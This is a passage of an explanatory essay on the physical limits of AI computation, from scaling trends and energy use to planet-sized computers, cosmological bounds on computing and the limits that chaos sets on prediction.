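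Today's solar panels average about 40 watts per square metre over day, night and bad weather. AI alone would need 50 million square kilometres of them, a third of the world's land, and the other users of the enlarged supply would need more than all the remaining land. Even perfect panels would need about a quarter as much land.

The figure in the space row, by contrast, is too low. A billion times 2,000 terawatts is 2 × 10²⁴ watts, about half a percent of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. An AI industry that used the Sun's entire output would gain about two more orders of magnitude.

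AI has already used some of its room to grow on Earth. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, by Heffernan, collects figures showing that energy efficiency has improved about 1.34-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that AI's electricity use is nearly doubling every year. Two doublings since 2024 would bring it to about 28 gigawatts, or 0.8% of the world's electricity, though the true figure could easily be half or double that.

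Rebuilding the table with these numbers gives:

| Source of growth | Estimate of February 2025 | Recount for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 11 |
| Chips | 6 | 6 |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | 5 |
| Energy in space | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 33 | 33 |

The total comes out the same by coincidence. The software row alone could still be off by four or more in either direction.

Neither column shows the gap between a chip's peak efficiency and that of a real training run. With the overhead that Infobae allows for cooling, 100,000 GPUs draw about 290 megawatts, so the Astra run used some 2.6 × 10¹⁵ joules, as much as 140,000 brains use in thirty years. It got about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP from each joule, about 25 times less than the 10¹³ at the start of the chip row, which is a chip's peak rate on low-precision numbers. The shortfall comes from cooling, higher-precision numbers and time spent waiting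 for data.

### How fast it is growing

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would come in 2029, three years after the model that figure was meant to describe. Heffernan breaks the growth down into 1.7 times as many chips, runs 1.5 times as long and chips 1.4 times as fast each year. Runs cannot keep getting longer, because a company that trains for years finishes behind a rival that started later with better hardware. Epoch AI expects that this could slow growth after 2027. With only more and faster chips, compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year.

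Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre in December 2025 could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month, and that Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Even that site would need nearly two years to perform 10²⁹ FLOP.

Genewein and colleagues consider their figure of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, which includes better algorithms, to be on the low side of published estimates. As effective compute has grown, the price customers pay to reach a fixed score on a set of tests has fallen five- to thirteenfold a year since 2023. If spending on hardware stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given job about fourfold a year, so work that costs a billion dollars now would cost about a thousand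 dollars in ten years.

Growing by 33 orders of magnitude would take 33 years at a tenfold increase each year. No serious forecaster expects the rate to last that long, and some expect it to end almost immediately.

### Dettmers and Fu on the end of scaling

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for getting large models to run on cheap hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who forecast superintelligence treat computing as abstract and forget that it is a physical process.

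Dettmers's main physical argument is about memory. A chip has to bring data together before it can calculate with them, and he says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed for arithmetic but help memory far less. Memory now takes up nearly all the area of a modern chip, and a designer who added more arithmetic units could not supply them with data. Dettmers thinks GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, he says, they have advanced through improvements that each work only once, such as faster memory and the move from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit. He expected gains from better connections between chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thought scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

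He also argues from economics that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, AI companies could make steady progress at roughly steady cost. Once GPUs stop improving, the cost of steady progress has to grow exponentially. A superintelligence would face the same constraint, so he expects it to fill gaps in what machines can do without causing runaway progress. He also counts a system as AGI only if it can do physical work, for which training data are expensive.

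Dan Fu, who works on GPU software at Together AI and teaches at the University of California, San Diego, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, that running finished models often uses less than 10%, and that better software could recover much of the rest. Fu also pointed out that the models of 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so they were weak evidence of what clusters of 100,000 new GPUs would produce.

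Astra was trained on such a cluster. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and OpenAI credits part of the model's ability to large investments in the main training run. Dettmers had wrongly suggested that Google's Gemini models of late 2025 might mark a plateau. His forecast for scaling could still come true by December 2027, but OpenAI's plans for 400,000 GPUs, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, make that look unlikely.

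The record on hardware is more mixed. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI finding that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown roughly 49% a year since 2023. At that rate it more than triples in three years, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. But much of the gain came from using numbers with fewer bits, as Dettmers said. After adjusting for number length, Nvidia's Rubin is hardly closer to the energy ceiling of present chip technology than the H100 was in 2023.

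Dettmers was right to distrust peak FLOPs. Epoch AI now rates chips partly on memory and the links between chips, and by that measure the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone. Moving data, the harder part, therefore improved faster than arithmetic. Dettmers had allowed for another year or two of such improvement.

His economic argument has held up best. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Investors have so far kept paying because of the returns, but spending cannot keep growing 90-fold every three years for long.

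The headroom Fu describes is real but fairly small, since going from 20% to 100% use of a chip is a fivefold gain, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. He and Dettmers were mostly arguing about the next factor of ten or a hundred. By January 2026 they agreed about much else. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both urged people to use AI agents, which Fu thought had become good enough to write the low-level programs that run on GPUs.

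Neither of them gives a reason to doubt the physical ceiling of 33 orders of magnitude. But if Dettmers's rule holds, and every tenfold increase in effective compute adds one equal step in ability, that ceiling is only 33 steps away. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about four steps in raw compute, and perhaps six once better algorithms are included, so using the whole Sun would allow between five and eight more jumps of that size. That could still be an enormous change, but it sounds much less godlike than a 10³³-fold increase in compute.

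### Factories, ore and heat

Software can spread in minutes, whereas chips and power stations take years to build. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in scaling around GPT-4.5 largely to the time needed to build data centres. A new chip factory takes about three years to build, and each wafer then takes months to process. Physics also limits how fast some steps can go. Manufacturers pull the silicon crystal for their wafers out of molten silicon at about a millimetre a minute, because the heat released by freezing has to escape, and pulling much faster spoils the crystal.

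The 2,000 terawatts in the Earth row would power a trillion chips at 2,000 watts each. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, shipping a trillion would take 300,000 years. But shipments had grown by about 65% since the previous quarter, and if that growth rate continued, they would total a trillion in six and a half years. Neither will happen, and knowing the ceiling doesn't help predict which is closer to the truth.

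Heat also limits how much energy the industry could use on Earth. Solar farms mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, though dark panels on pale desert absorb more. Fusion reactors, or power beamed down from orbit, would add new heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, 2,000 terawatts of added heat is about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, and would eventually warm the planet by around 3°C. An industry that needed much more energy would have to move into space. Genewein and colleagues warn that orbital data centres would also cause problems: rocket exhaust that weakens the ozone layer, pollution from old hardware burning up in the atmosphere, and collisions that set off more collisions.

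A shell of collectors that captured all of the Sun's power at the Earth's distance would have an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres. At one kilogram per square metre, it would use most of the mass of Mercury. The outside of the shell would have to radiate all of that power, so it would settle at about 120°C. Landauer's limit is a third higher at that temperature than at room temperature.

A shortage of energy probably wouldn't delay the project. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, which a square metre of collector nearby would supply in under an hour and a half if it turned a fifth of the sunlight into power. Making the collector would take far more energy, but if it took as much as making an ordinary solar panel, the collector would generate that much in about eight days. Growing from 28 gigawatts to the Sun's whole output takes 54 doublings, which at eight days each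 would take little more than a year. The actual pace would depend on how quickly mines and factories could produce more mines and factories, and no one has built a factory that copies itself from raw rock.

Living things show that physics permits such copying. Some bacteria that live on sunlight can double in about two hours. But a bacterium copies one design from convenient ingredients, while a factory would need to make many designs from rock. Genewein and colleagues compare the general problem with the universal constructor, a hypothetical machine that can build any object from a description, just as a universal computer can run any program. The comparison partly fails because a computer can represent any intermediate state in memory, while a half-built object has to hold together, stay cool and leave room for the tools that will finish it. There may therefore be no workable way to build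 some objects that would be stable once complete.

### A high ceiling and a slow climb

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, work out when self-improvement can run away. Suppose capability *I* grows at the rate *aIᵖ*, where *a* is a constant and *p* describes how strongly each gain helps produce the next. Capability would then become infinite within a finite time if *p* is greater than 1, but not if *p* is 1 or less.

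Three versions of this rule show that the ceiling has little effect on the pace of growth. Each starts at a rate that would give a tenfold increase in a year if growth stayed exponential, and each has to gain 33 orders of magnitude.

| Growth rate is proportional to | Time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|
| The square of capability (*p* = 2) | 5 months |
| Capability (*p* = 1) | 33 years |
| The square root of capability (*p* = ½) | 27 million billion years |

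An observer could hardly distinguish the three in the first few weeks. Real growth need not follow any single value of *p*, and Jafari and colleagues show that limits on power, cooling and data movement can rule out runaway growth whatever the initial value. Genewein and colleagues expect an S-shaped curve, in which growth speeds up and then slows as obstacles mount.

Electricity is likely to be an early obstacle. If AI's electricity use keeps doubling every year, it will reach 10 to 30% of the world's supply in about four or five years. After that it can grow only about as fast as the supply. At 4% a year, the 3,000-fold increase in the Earth row would take two centuries, or 23 years if robots built power plants fast enough to double the supply every two years.

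Software faces no such delay, so Davidson and colleagues treat an intelligence explosion from software alone as possible. They originally estimated that AI improving only its own software could gain about 13 orders of magnitude. Better chips would raise the total to 19, and more chips and power plants would raise it to 24 on Earth or 33 with the Sun's energy. Software gains could come fastest, but their limit is the least certain. Ideas for better software also need testing, and Genewein and colleagues note that AI researchers running at digital speed would still have to wait for the results of ever larger experiments. If the test is a training run on the scale of Astra's, each result takes three to four months.

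## Planet-sized computers and the reachable universe

The Sun's whole output could power many separate computers or one enormous one. In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), Anders Sandberg studied computers the size of a planet or larger, which enthusiasts call Jupiter brains. More matter gives a computer more memory and lets it do more things at once. But it doesn't speed up a chain of thought in which each step needs the result of the last, and past a certain size, adding matter slows the chain down because signals have further to travel.

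### Density, speed, cooling and cables

Sandberg measures delay by counting how many steps one part of a machine completes while a signal crosses the whole:

delay in steps = length ÷ (signal speed × time per step)

If a brain is 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at 100 metres per second and each step takes a thousandth of a second, a signal crosses it in one step. Jupiter is 143,000 kilometres wide, so light takes 0.48 seconds to cross it. A chip that ticks 3 billion times a second would complete 1.4 billion steps in that time, and a faster chip would complete even more before the signal arrived.

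Packing the parts more tightly shortens the delay, but gravity limits how much matter can sit in one place. The pressure at the centre of a ball grows with the squares of its density and radius. Sandberg roughly estimates that the bonds in diamond give way at 164 billion pascals, about 1.6 million times the air pressure at sea level. A solid diamond ball could therefore have a radius of at most 9,760 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's. A material half as dense and just as strong could form a ball twice as wide with four times the mass. A computer as wide as Jupiter would need a material as strong as diamond with about a seventh of its density, and no known foam is that strong and light. Sandberg also considers holding up the outer layers by spinning the machine, by giving its parts electric charges that repel each other, or by firing streams of magnetic pellets at them from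 below.

Cooling, by contrast, favours spreading a machine out, because that gives it more surface from which to radiate heat. Sandberg's example is Zeus, a diamond ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. He keeps it at 4 kelvin, just above the 3 kelvin of the space around it. At that temperature it can radiate only 10 billion watts, less than the 28 billion or so that AI already uses on Earth. By Landauer's limit, this is enough to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits per second. At 300 kelvin, Zeus could erase about 600,000 times as many bits per second, but each erasure would take 75 times as much energy.

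Cables take up most of the space in Zeus. Sandberg divides it into processing nodes 0.3 millimetres wide, each linked to a hundred others, and assumes that only one link in a hundred is long. Even so, the long cables need about 2,200 times as much space as the nodes. The nodes form a shell 1,350 metres thick around a core of cable, rather like the grey matter on the surface of a brain.

Sandberg counts 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, but this must be a slip, because that many nodes would fill several hundred thousand planets as big as Zeus. The shell has room for about 5 × 10²⁸. If each node performs a trillion operations per second, Zeus performs 5 × 10⁴⁰. Lloyd calculated about the same rate for just five kilograms of ordinary matter in which every atom computes. Sandberg allows that each node could contain up to a trillion smaller processors, which would greatly raise the figure. But even at the lower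 figure, Zeus's cooling at 4 kelvin allows it to erase only one bit per 200 million operations, so its computation has to be almost perfectly reversible.

### Is a Jupiter brain one mind?

By Sandberg's figures, a signal crosses a brain in a thousandth of a second. A mind that runs a million times faster can then be only about 30 centimetres across if its parts are to stay as closely connected, or three metres if the crossing takes ten milliseconds instead. Jupiter has room for some 5 × 10²⁵ machines 30 centimetres wide, but messages from one side of the planet to the other would seem slow to minds this fast.

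| Machine | Light crosses it in | Time for a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 0.06 seconds | 17 hours |
| A computer as wide as Jupiter | 0.48 seconds | 5.5 days |
| A swarm around the Sun at the Earth's distance | 17 minutes | 32 years |
| A computer as wide as the Milky Way | 100,000 years | 100 billion years |

A slower mind could be larger. Sandberg points out that a person's mind reacts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and that light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. He takes that distance as the maximum size of a human-like mind running at normal speed. By the same rule, a single mind that filled Jupiter would have to run about five times slower than a person's.

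Sandberg thinks a large mind could avoid this by working in layers, as brains do. Fast, low-level parts of the brain handle most perception and movement, and slower parts correct them. People then feel that they consciously started actions that the lower parts began several hundred milliseconds earlier. They still feel like one person even after surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could have many more layers, and that the top ones would feel as if they were acting in real time.

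This is decent evidence that a mind can feel unified without much communication between its parts, but weaker evidence that such a mind would act as one. In some laboratory tests, the two halves of a divided brain, only centimetres apart, give different answers to the same question. Two fast minds on opposite sides of Jupiter would wait eleven days of their own time for a reply, and in a swarm around the Sun they would wait up to 63 years. Either could change its mind about almost anything in that time.

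A fast Jupiter brain would therefore be one mind only roughly as a large company is. Its parts could share aims and records, and a slow central process could settle the big questions, but nearly all the thinking would be local. It could still be a superintelligence by DeepMind's definition, which compares a system with a large group of experts without requiring a single point of view. It would do best on work that divides easily, such as testing many designs at once. A machine 30 centimetres across could do about as well on a long proof in which every step depends on the one before.

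### How many processors make a black hole?

Enough matter in one place collapses into a black hole. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Dan Roberts, a physicist who has worked at MIT and the investment firm Sequoia Capital, calculates that a pile of roughly 10³⁷ GPUs would collapse this way.

He starts from one of Nvidia's servers, which holds eight H100 GPUs, has a mass of 130 kilograms and takes up 0.15 cubic metres. Its density is 867 kilograms per cubic metre, a little less than that of water. A ball of mass *M* is a black hole if its radius is 2*GM*/*c*² or less, where *G* is the gravitational constant. As the ball grows, its mass rises with the cube of its radius, so a large enough ball of any density reaches this point. For density ρ the radius is:

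*R* = √(3*c*² ÷ 8π*G*ρ) = 4.3 × 10¹¹ metres

This is 2.9 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the edge of the pile would lie in the asteroid belt. The pile would have a mass of 2.9 × 10³⁸ kilograms, or about 146 million Suns. At 16.25 kilograms per GPU, it would contain 1.8 × 10³⁷ GPUs, which agrees with Roberts.

The calculation assumes that the servers keep their shape until the last one goes on. They would fail long before that.

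| Radius of the pile | GPUs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 metres | 8 | One running server, cooled only by radiating from its surface, reaches 330°C |
| 98 kilometres | 2 × 10¹⁷ | Each square metre at the centre carries a hundred tonnes |
| 39,000 kilometres | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | The pressure would break the bonds in diamond |
| Depends on how far it is crushed | 4 × 10²⁹ | At about three times the Sun's mass, even the matter in neutron stars gives way |
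| 4.3 × 10¹¹ metres | 1.8 × 10³⁷ | The pile would be a black hole without any crushing |

Once the pile had burnt out and cooled, only the resistance of its own matter would hold it up, and about one 50-millionth of Roberts's number of GPUs would be enough to collapse into a black hole. Sandberg's most extreme design, Chronos, has a similar problem. It packs about 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms into a ball with a radius of 100 kilometres and relies on rapid rotation to keep it from collapsing. But that much mass forms a black hole once it is squeezed within a radius of 740,000 kilometres. Even if the ball's surface moved at nearly the speed of light, it would have thousands of times too little spin to prevent this.

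None of this limits the total number of processors, because servers can be placed in separate orbits, where they don't press on one another. If the pile were spread out to a hundredth of its density, it would take ten times as many processors to form a black hole, but light would also take ten times as long to cross a pile that large. Light already takes 48 minutes to cross Roberts's original pile.

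Roberts lists powers that people attribute to a machine with unlimited computation: answering questions from the whole of human knowledge, solving science, creating artificial life, and simulating people so exactly that it could blackmail them by torturing the copies. He asks whether any would be possible with 10³⁷ GPUs but not with 10³⁶, and names none. He expects the first two to need far less computation, since people do science without any GPUs, and says he doesn't know about the others. He concludes that physical limits probably don't matter if AI is a technology, however transformative, but probably do if one imagines it as an infinitely powerful god.

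The distinction is a good one, but a limit of 10³⁷ GPUs is too high to rule out the most extreme risks of AI, as Roberts wants physics to do. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is also Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. By this crude measure, ten billion minds running a million times faster than people would need 10¹⁶ GPUs, 21 orders of magnitude below the limit. A billion simulated people would need a billion GPUs, or 10²⁴ if an exact copy took a quadrillion times more computation. The limit rules out infinite computation, but hardly any of the dangers people describe require it.

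### What the universe could have computed so far

If spreading the processors out avoids a collapse, the next limit is the amount of matter within reach. In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd estimated how many operations all the matter in the visible universe could have performed since the Big Bang, using the same quantum limit as for the ultimate laptop and ignoring factors of less than about ten.

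1. Light has had 13.8 billion years to travel, so he takes the radius of the visible universe as about 1.3 × 10²⁶ metres and its volume as roughly the cube of that.
2. At an average density of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, this volume holds about 2 × 10⁵¹ kilograms of matter, or 2 × 10⁶⁸ joules.
3. Dividing by ħ gives a maximum of about 2 × 10¹⁰² operations per second.
4. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so the total is roughly 10¹²⁰ operations.

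The same total comes from dividing the age of the universe by the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and squaring the result. The total grows with the square of the age because an older universe has had more time to compute and has more matter within view. For memory, Lloyd imagines turning all the matter into radiation, as in the laptop, and gets 10⁹⁰ bits. If gravity can store information too, the maximum may be as high as 10¹²⁰ bits, but nobody has the quantum theory of gravity needed to settle this.

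Lloyd also estimated how much computing humans had done. He assumed a billion computers, each performing 10¹⁴ operations per second for about three years, for a total of 10³¹ operations. Because computing had grown so fast, he put the total for all computing up to 2001 at no more than about twice that. If all of the 28 gigawatts that AI now uses powered Nvidia's Rubin chips running at full speed, the chips would match that total in about three days. Even in a full year, they would perform only about 2 × 10³³ operations.

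10¹²⁰ operations is an upper limit on computing by anyone who has ever lived. A quantum computer would also need at least that many to simulate the universe's whole history directly, so nobody inside the universe could run such a simulation. Lloyd also suggests, more controversially, that the universe itself has performed 10¹²⁰ operations, nearly all of them particles moving and colliding. All three readings count an operation as a change to a clearly different state, so Jordan's objection to the laptop applies here too.

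### Dyson's plan for thinking forever

Lloyd's total covers the past, and it keeps rising as the universe ages. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether thought could go on forever with a fixed amount of energy, and he found a way it might.

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not its material, so it could move into a colder body. At half the temperature, it would think half as fast and use half the energy per thought, so its power use would fall to a quarter. As space cooled, the mind could cool with it and make its energy last longer and longer.

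The difficulty is getting rid of heat. Dyson showed that the most heat a fixed amount of matter can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, whereas the heat the mind produces falls only with the square. Below a certain temperature, the mind would produce more heat than it could radiate. His solution was for the mind to hibernate for a growing share of the time while its radiator kept working.

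Suppose that the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall in proportion to *t*⁻ᵖ, where *t* is the age of the universe. The average rate of thought then falls as *t*⁻²ᵖ and the average power use as *t*⁻³ᵖ. Over all future time, the total number of thoughts is infinite if *p* is at most ½, and the total energy used is finite if *p* is greater than ⅓. Any value between the two meets both conditions, and Dyson chose ⅜.

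By the time the universe is 10,000 times its present age, such a mind has cooled from 300 kelvin to 9.5 and is awake for about a thirtieth of the time. On average it thinks 1,000 times more slowly than at the start and uses about 30,000 times less power. Its total thought grows without limit, but only with the fourth root of time, so doubling the total takes 16 times as long. For a society as complex as present humanity, Dyson's formula puts the energy needed for all eternity at about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in a few hours.

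In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They call the cause dark energy. In the simplest theory, every cubic metre of space contains the same amount of it, even as the universe expands. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argue that such dark energy makes Dyson's plan unworkable.

Such a universe has a horizon, a distance beyond which space carries things away too fast for any signal to reach us. According to quantum theory, this horizon fills space with faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A mind can't get colder than this without running a refrigerator, which uses more energy than it saves. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

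Krauss and Starkman go further and argue that hibernation fails in any universe that expands forever. Anything that hibernates needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break with nobody awake to repair it. A finite machine also has finite memory, so it must either erase old thoughts, which takes energy, or repeat itself.

*The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson accepted that his plan fails if the acceleration continues, but argued that its central idea still works if the minds use analogue computers instead of digital ones. According to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to research on the far future of the universe, *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* argues that hibernation might work if the acceleration follows a more complicated pattern.

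The minimum temperature therefore depends on whether dark energy stays constant. In 2025 the DESI survey, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy may be weakening, though the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. If it fades away completely, there will be no minimum temperature, and only the objections about clocks and memory will remain.

### A limit on all future computation

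If dark energy is constant, only a finite amount of computation can still be done. Krauss and Starkman calculated that amount in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004). They imagine a civilisation that collects as much energy as possible by sending out self-copying machines in every direction at almost the speed of light. The machines turn all the matter they meet into radiation, perhaps by feeding it through tiny black holes, and beam the energy home.

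A civilisation that sends out machines to collect energy can bring home only a small fraction of the energy inside the horizon. Because space is expanding, a machine that goes more than halfway to the horizon can't send anything back, so the civilisation can draw on only an eighth of the volume. The expansion also stretches the returning light, which reduces its energy to an eighth on average. The civilisation therefore collects 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 of the energy that is within the horizon today, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

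It then uses this energy as cheaply as physics allows, at the minimum temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. By Landauer's limit, each bit costs 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules:

3.5 × 10⁶⁷ ÷ (2.6 × 10⁻⁵³) = 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits

If the machines stayed where they are and sent home answers instead of energy, they would do about a sixth as much computation in total. This would avoid the energy lost as light is stretched, but each machine would have only a limited time to compute before losing contact with home. If dark energy grew stronger with time, the limit would be lower.

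This limit applies to bits that a machine processes irreversibly, whereas Lloyd's similar figure of 10¹²⁰ is a count of operations. A reversible computer could perform more operations than this number, as long as it seldom had to correct errors or clear its memory.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 months to two years, can't continue for more than 600 years. AI capacity has been growing faster than that. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every operation erased a bit, it would use up all the computation their limit allows in about 200 years. The speed of light would stop this growth much sooner. In 200 years a civilisation can reach only the 100,000 or so stars within 200 light years, and the volume it controls can grow no faster than the cube of time, which is too slow to sustain exponential growth.

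### Should a civilisation wait for a colder universe?

Nearly all of the 10¹²⁰ depends on waiting until space is colder. If used today, with the heat going into space at 3 kelvin, the same 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules would erase only about 10⁹⁰ bits, 30 orders of magnitude fewer.

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) suggests that we may see no sign of aliens because old civilisations have claimed their territory and gone dormant until computing takes less energy. The background radiation will take about 1.4 trillion years to cool to its minimum. After that, the energy in the Earth's mass could power more computation than burning the entire visible universe would now. Waiting would also increase a civilisation's computation far more than expanding would. By the paper's estimates, spreading at 99% of the speed of light would gain it about 70,000 times the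 mass of one supercluster of galaxies, while waiting would multiply the computation each joule can power by 10³⁰.

They don't expect any computer to reach the theoretical maximum. At the minimum temperature, a computer the size of a supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. A more practical machine would start when space has cooled to about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, in 270 billion years, and could erase about 10⁹³ bits in all. A message would take 326 million years to cross it, so it would be even less of a single mind than a Jupiter brain.

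Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, found a mistake in the reasoning behind the hypothesis. Under Landauer's limit, erasing a bit moves a fixed amount of disorder elsewhere. The energy required depends on temperature only if the disorder goes into something that is already as disordered as its energy allows, such as the background radiation. Today's universe is full of things far from that state.

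In the simplest example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one powers a computer that erases bits. The disorder from those bits can go into the colder object until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how much disorder the two objects could still absorb at the start, not on the temperature of space, so a civilisation would gain nothing by waiting to do this. Bennett and colleagues report that Sandberg confirmed their summary of his argument was fair.

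Waiting does help once a civilisation has brought everything it controls to a single temperature. Then the only difference left to exploit is between its own matter and the colder space outside. With an engine of the best possible kind, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

*T*ₘ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ₘ/*T*)

where *T*ₘ is the starting temperature of the matter and *T* is that of space. For matter at 3 kelvin, this comes to 0.31 if the civilisation acts when space has cooled to 1.5 kelvin, and to 94 if it waits until space is at 0.03 kelvin. Using up each small difference as soon as it appears yields almost nothing.

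That situation is very far off, since a civilisation would first have to take control of all the matter it can reach and use it up. Bennett and colleagues argue that until then, the cooling of space is a reason to expand. Even matter useless as fuel would be worth having, because a civilisation could build it into insulated boxes and fill them with today's background radiation. As space cooled, the boxes would stay warm, and the temperature difference could power more computation. If advanced aliens exist and want to compute as much as possible, they have no physical reason to be dormant now.

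## Predicting a pinball: limits on knowledge of the future

Even a civilisation that controlled all the energy within reach could predict the future only as well as it knew the present. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all this information. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to such a mind, and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

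The demon needs perfect information. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that no machine can get it, and that in many systems nearly perfect information is not enough. They rely on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Someone who knows the present state of a chaotic system almost exactly may still know next to nothing about its state a little later.

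### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a simple example in which a ball bounces between three round disks without losing speed. The disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between disks is 5 centimetres.

Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different points, and because the disk is curved, its surface faces a slightly different way at each point. The difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles it, so the balls leave on paths that spread apart at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is:

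new distance ≥ (2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, 12 bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres or more. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if two balls start an atom's width apart and one hits the next disk in the middle, the other misses it completely. More thinking doesn't improve the prediction, because the geometry is easy and the only missing information is the ball's exact starting position.

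The same rule shows how little a better measurement adds. Suppose a prediction is useful until the error reaches a size *D*. An error that starts at *ε* gets there after *N* bounces, where *ε* × 5ᴺ = *D*. Taking logarithms gives:

*N* = log(*D*/*ε*) ÷ log 5

Measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by log 10 ÷ log 5, or 1.4 bounces, however precise the instrument already was. Doubling a 12-bounce forecast would take a measurement about 200 million times more precise.

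| Starting error | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 centimetres |
|---|---|
| A millimetre | 2 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 22 |
| The Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres | 48 |

Heninger puts the limit at 12 bounces because he takes an atom's width as the best precision that quantum mechanics allows. That is too pessimistic for a whole pinball. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the uncertainty in position multiplied by the uncertainty in velocity, and this minimum is smaller for heavier objects. An 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second could in principle reach the first disk with a position uncertainty of only about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow 22 bounces to be predicted. Making the starting error 10 million times smaller than Heninger's therefore adds only ten bounces.

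Rough surfaces, heat, air and the gravity of nearby objects would spoil a real forecast much sooner. A 70-kilogram person standing a metre from the table pulls the ball about 6 × 10⁻¹² metres off course between one bounce and the next, and 14 bounces later that deviation has grown to more than 2 centimetres. To predict further ahead, a machine would have to keep track of everyone in the room.

### Why weather forecasts stop at about two weeks

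In pinball, a smaller starting error always lets us predict the ball's path a little further ahead. The same may not be true of the atmosphere. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors in the weather grow faster than large ones, because small eddies of air turn over faster. An error in one eddy spreads to eddies twice as wide, then to eddies twice as wide again, and each step takes longer than the last.

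Suppose an error takes five days to spread from eddies 500 kilometres across to eddies 1,000 kilometres across. In the kind of turbulence that Lorenz modelled, each earlier doubling takes about 0.63 times as long as the one after it. A forecaster who measures eddies 250 kilometres across therefore gains about three days. Halving the width again adds about two more, and a third halving adds just over one. The error still reaches the 1,000-kilometre eddies within 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days, however fine the measurements.

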